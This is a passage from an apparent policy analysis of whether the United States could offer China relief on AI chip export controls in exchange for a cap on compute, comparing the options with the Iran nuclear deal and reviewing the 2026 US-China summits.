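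China could import more chips under the cap if it retired its own to make room. That would make its computing more efficient but hurt the industry Beijing is trying to build. A looser cap would leave more room for American chips but give less warning if China broke it. The United States could instead offer something else, such as lower tariffs. That would make the deal more like Iran's, but it would no longer be chip relief.

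The form of the relief also determines how easily Washington could withdraw it.

| Form of relief | What Washington could stop | What China would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered in instalments | The next instalment | Every chip already delivered |
| Rented computing outside China | The service itself, within days if the operator knows its customer | Any model already trained and copied |
| High-bandwidth memory | The next shipment | Every chip already built with it |
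| Chipmaking tools | The next sale, and perhaps servicing | The tools, and what engineers had learned from them |

Delivered chips, like the frozen money that Iran recovered, cannot be taken back, and they stay useful for some time. If the fastest chips doubled in speed every two years, for example, a Chinese company cut off today would own chips half as fast as the best after two years and a quarter as fast after four. McGuire similarly expects that a halt in sales would take a few years to have its full effect. Iran's oil exports, by contrast, fell by more than half within nine months of the American withdrawal.

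Delivering chips in small instalments would limit what either side could lose at once, as the monthly payments under the 2013 interim deal did. But Iran spent its oil money and needed more the next month, whereas China would keep using the chips it had already received. After three years of quarterly deliveries, it would have twelve instalments in use, and Washington could withhold only future ones. CNAS also warns that companies can easily redirect chips once they are inside China, so inspectors would have to track each one.

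Rented computing comes closest to a waiver. McGuire said that if China did all its work on American cloud services, Washington could in effect shut it off at the press of a button. Both he and Mallaby recognised that it is hard to know which customers are Chinese. The November rule partly addresses this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if their supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or risk losing future supplies.

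The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 has about 15,800 units (989.5 × 16), so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, these could do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, roughly a thousandth of what the 750,000 licensed H200s could do. The rule adds up linked data centres but apparently not separate ones, so a company might rent just under the limit in several places, though it would struggle to train one model across them.

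Washington could use these licences to control the amount of relief fairly precisely. It could approve a fixed amount of rented computing each quarter, with reports on how Chinese customers used it, and refuse renewal if China exceeded its cap. A Chinese cap would have to count compute by user, so it would include this rented computing.

Beijing has good reasons to dislike the arrangement. Chinese companies would run their most valuable projects on machines that a foreign government could switch off, and foreign operators could observe them. Iran refused a similar dependence in 2005, when it turned down the Europeans' offer of guaranteed reactor fuel.

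Chipmaking tools are the closest to what China asked for in 2025, but they are also the hardest relief to reverse, because a factory can keep producing chips after the sales stop. Washington also could not offer them on its own, because the five companies that McGuire says make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment include ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Memory falls in between. A supplier could match its shipments to the number of new chips the cap allowed, though China would keep every chip it had finished.

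### What Washington could promise

The chip controls are mostly Commerce Department regulations, so a president can relax them more easily than Obama could relax sanctions that Congress had written into law. A president can tighten them again just as easily, and one president has changed their direction several times. The market has changed with them, as the table shows.

Fortune (2025) said the August 2025 revenue share turned the controls into "something like a bargaining chip" and quoted Bessent asking why the government should not extend the model to other industries. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) called the H20 question "a clear case of either all-in or all-out". On security grounds that is right, since the fee the seller paid does not make a chip less useful to an army.

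| Date | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington restricts the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet earlier limits | Chatham House |
| July 2025 | It reverses that decision | CFR |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD reportedly agree to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China | Semafor |
| December 2025 | Trump announces H200 sales in exchange for 25 per cent | FDD |
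| January 2026 | The government starts to review H200 applications case by case | The Express Tribune |
| By May 2026 | About ten Chinese companies have permission to buy | Stan |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts rented computing and sales to five more countries | Morrison Foerster |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia announces that it no longer ships licensed chips to China | The Express Tribune |

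Washington collects the 25 per cent as a tariff, because the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The revenue gives the government some reason to keep allowing sales, but not enough to sway a president who had decided that the chips were dangerous. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, so the tariff would have raised about $600 million at most.

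Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for ending the shipments and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The government could license the sales but could not guarantee a supply of chips, much as it had lifted sanctions on Iran but could not bring large banks back.

Congress could make the relief more durable by writing it into law, but it is moving towards tighter controls. The House has passed a bill that would extend the controls to remote access. Tang describes Senate bills that would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, make the Commerce Department track the chips, and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. The power to review licences would give opponents of a deal with China a role like the one Congress had in reviewing the Iran deal. In *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic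 Statecraft*, Esposito and Sergi (2026) describe a "triangular standoff" between Congress, the White House and the chip industry that has replaced the earlier consensus for restriction.

China would be better protected than Iran was in one respect, because it would keep the chips it had already received if a later president cancelled the deal. But that would worry Washington, which could not punish cheating by taking the chips back. Rented computing would reassure Washington and worry Beijing, because Washington could cut off access. The second and third premises therefore conflict, as they did in Iran's case, where waivers that lasted a few months deterred investors. Splitting the relief into small steps would reduce the danger for both sides but would not remove the conflict.

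### What China's leaders could say at home

Rouhani could defend Iran's limits because thousands of centrifuges were still running with the powers' consent. The nearest Chinese equivalent would be a domestic chip industry that kept growing under the cap, and laboratories that kept training models. Beijing also claims a right similar to Iran's right to enrich. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 declared that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed attempts to obstruct other countries' development. No treaty supports this claim the way Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supported Iran's, but Chinese leaders could use it to explain to a domestic audience what China is defending.

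The comparison fails because Iran and China start from different positions. Before 2015 the Security Council was demanding that Iran stop enriching altogether, so any centrifuge Iran was allowed to keep looked like a gain. Nobody has demanded that China stop building data centres, and as a permanent member it could veto any resolution that did. China has also not accepted any treaty limit on compute that others could accuse it of breaking. A one-sided cap at any level would therefore be a loss compared with the present, and China's leaders would have to explain why the United States had no cap.

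Chinese officials have so far described AI cooperation as something both countries do. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, announcing the planned dialogue in May 2026, said it should make AI contribute to "the progress of human civilization", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. In Shenzhen that November, Xi called on the two countries to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Beijing was much less receptive to limits on AI progress. Stan reported that it dismissed the AI industry's own proposal to slow down as fearmongering.

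China's pursuit of technological independence makes a cap even harder to argue for. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* says self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing has been a Communist Party goal since 2020 and argues that American controls strengthened it. Asia Times describes state media and commentators who presented American interest in AI talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race. After such commentary, accepting a one-sided limit would look like giving up a winning position.

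McGuire doubts that Beijing would accept arms control in good faith even on better terms, because Beijing sees arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Mallaby is more hopeful after an eight-day visit and some 30 conversations, during which Chinese researchers and executives raised AI safety without prompting. He admits this is thin evidence, and the man who translated his book into Chinese warned him that the party had little willingness to do anything but accelerate. As McGuire pointed out, China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. But that treaty let China keep its nuclear weapons, so it is a precedent for China accepting unequal rules that favoured it.

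A limit that China wanted anyway would be easier to defend. The chief executive of one Chinese company told Mallaby that he was unsure how much longer it could publish its models for anyone to download. Mallaby expects Beijing to restrict such models to protect its own cyber security. Beijing could call the restriction a voluntary measure, as Iran described its own limits in 2015, and trade it for some relief. But this would limit access to Chinese models while leaving China's computing power uncapped.

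### Limits on China alone or on both countries

The best argument for a one-sided cap is that an American government might sign it. Trump said on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. A cap on China alone would require nothing of American companies, including access to their laboratories for Chinese inspectors. It would also preserve the American lead, which McGuire considers safer than managing the technology jointly with a government that treats the United States as its main adversary.

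Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, gives a safety reason for keeping the US lead over China. According to Domino Theory's summary, it argues that if China caught up, companies in both countries would release models faster and with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic gains commercially from its rivals' shortage of chips, but its argument could still be right. Bessent made a related point about diplomacy, saying he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead.

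The case against capping China alone depends on which danger the cap is meant to address. The powers feared an Iranian bomb because of who would control it, so a limit on Iran addressed the whole problem. But people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control have at least as much reason to worry about American laboratories, which are ahead. A cap on China would reduce that risk only to the extent that a longer lead persuaded American companies to take more care. Scher and colleagues regard more powerful AI as dangerous whoever builds it, so they want a coalition led by both countries to accept the restrictions. A one-sided cap makes more sense if the fear is of Chinese military or cyber power.

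Mutual caps would also give China American restraint, which would be more durable than access to chips because it would not depend on a Commerce Department licence. The further behind China was, the more that restraint would be worth to it. Both sides would be limiting compute, so they could agree on a ratio between their concessions, which the Iran negotiators could not do with centrifuges and bank access. Mutual caps would also allow more precise remedies than the Iran deal did. If the United States exceeded its limit by 10%, China could do the same, and the rest of the agreement might survive.

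A mutual cap would not necessarily last either. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, even though it limited Russia too. In one way, Washington would be more tempted to leave a mutual cap than a one-sided one, because leaving would free American companies as well as end the chip relief. The ratio between the two countries' caps would also be contentious. A ratio based on existing chips would fix China far below the United States, while an equal one would give up the American lead. An unequal ratio can fail, as it did when Japan came to resent its share under the 1922 naval treaty and left the system in the 1930s.

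A cap on China alone looks easier for Washington to sign but less likely to last. Better algorithms would let China do more with a fixed number of chips, which would weaken the protection the cap gives Washington, while China's growing chip industry would reduce its need for relief. Iran's oil trade did not lose its value in that way. If Feith and McGuire are right that Chinese chips will fall further behind, the relief would stay valuable for longer, and a one-sided deal would be more likely to last than this suggests.

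A temporary trade, like the 2013 interim deal with Iran, seems more plausible than a full cap. For six months, China could declare its largest training runs and Washington could approve a fixed amount of rented computing. Either side could stop without having lost much. American laboratories could also declare their runs without giving up much of their lead, which would make the arrangement easier for Beijing to defend.

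Even this would meet resistance from both camps in the American debate. McGuire, who suspects that Beijing sees the talks as a chance to extract concessions, wants Washington to tighten the controls while it negotiates. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Domino Theory, thinks that publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying would make technical talks on safety harder. MacCarthy and Schonander's plan for a modest exchange of technical practices avoids this dispute but gives up the main inducement the United States could offer.

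### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two presidents met three times between May and November, and neither government announced a limit on compute, with or without chip relief in exchange. In Beijing in May they discussed AI safety and signed nothing. The US trade representative said chip export controls had not come up, according to Stan. The presidents did agree to start a dialogue, which Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the first on AI under the Trump administration.

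At the September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

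After the hour-long November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, so the meeting brought no further relief. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

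The AI commitments the two governments have described are modest, and all apply to both countries. On trade, earlier meetings produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended a truce until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to deal with the tariff cuts and the future of the truce.
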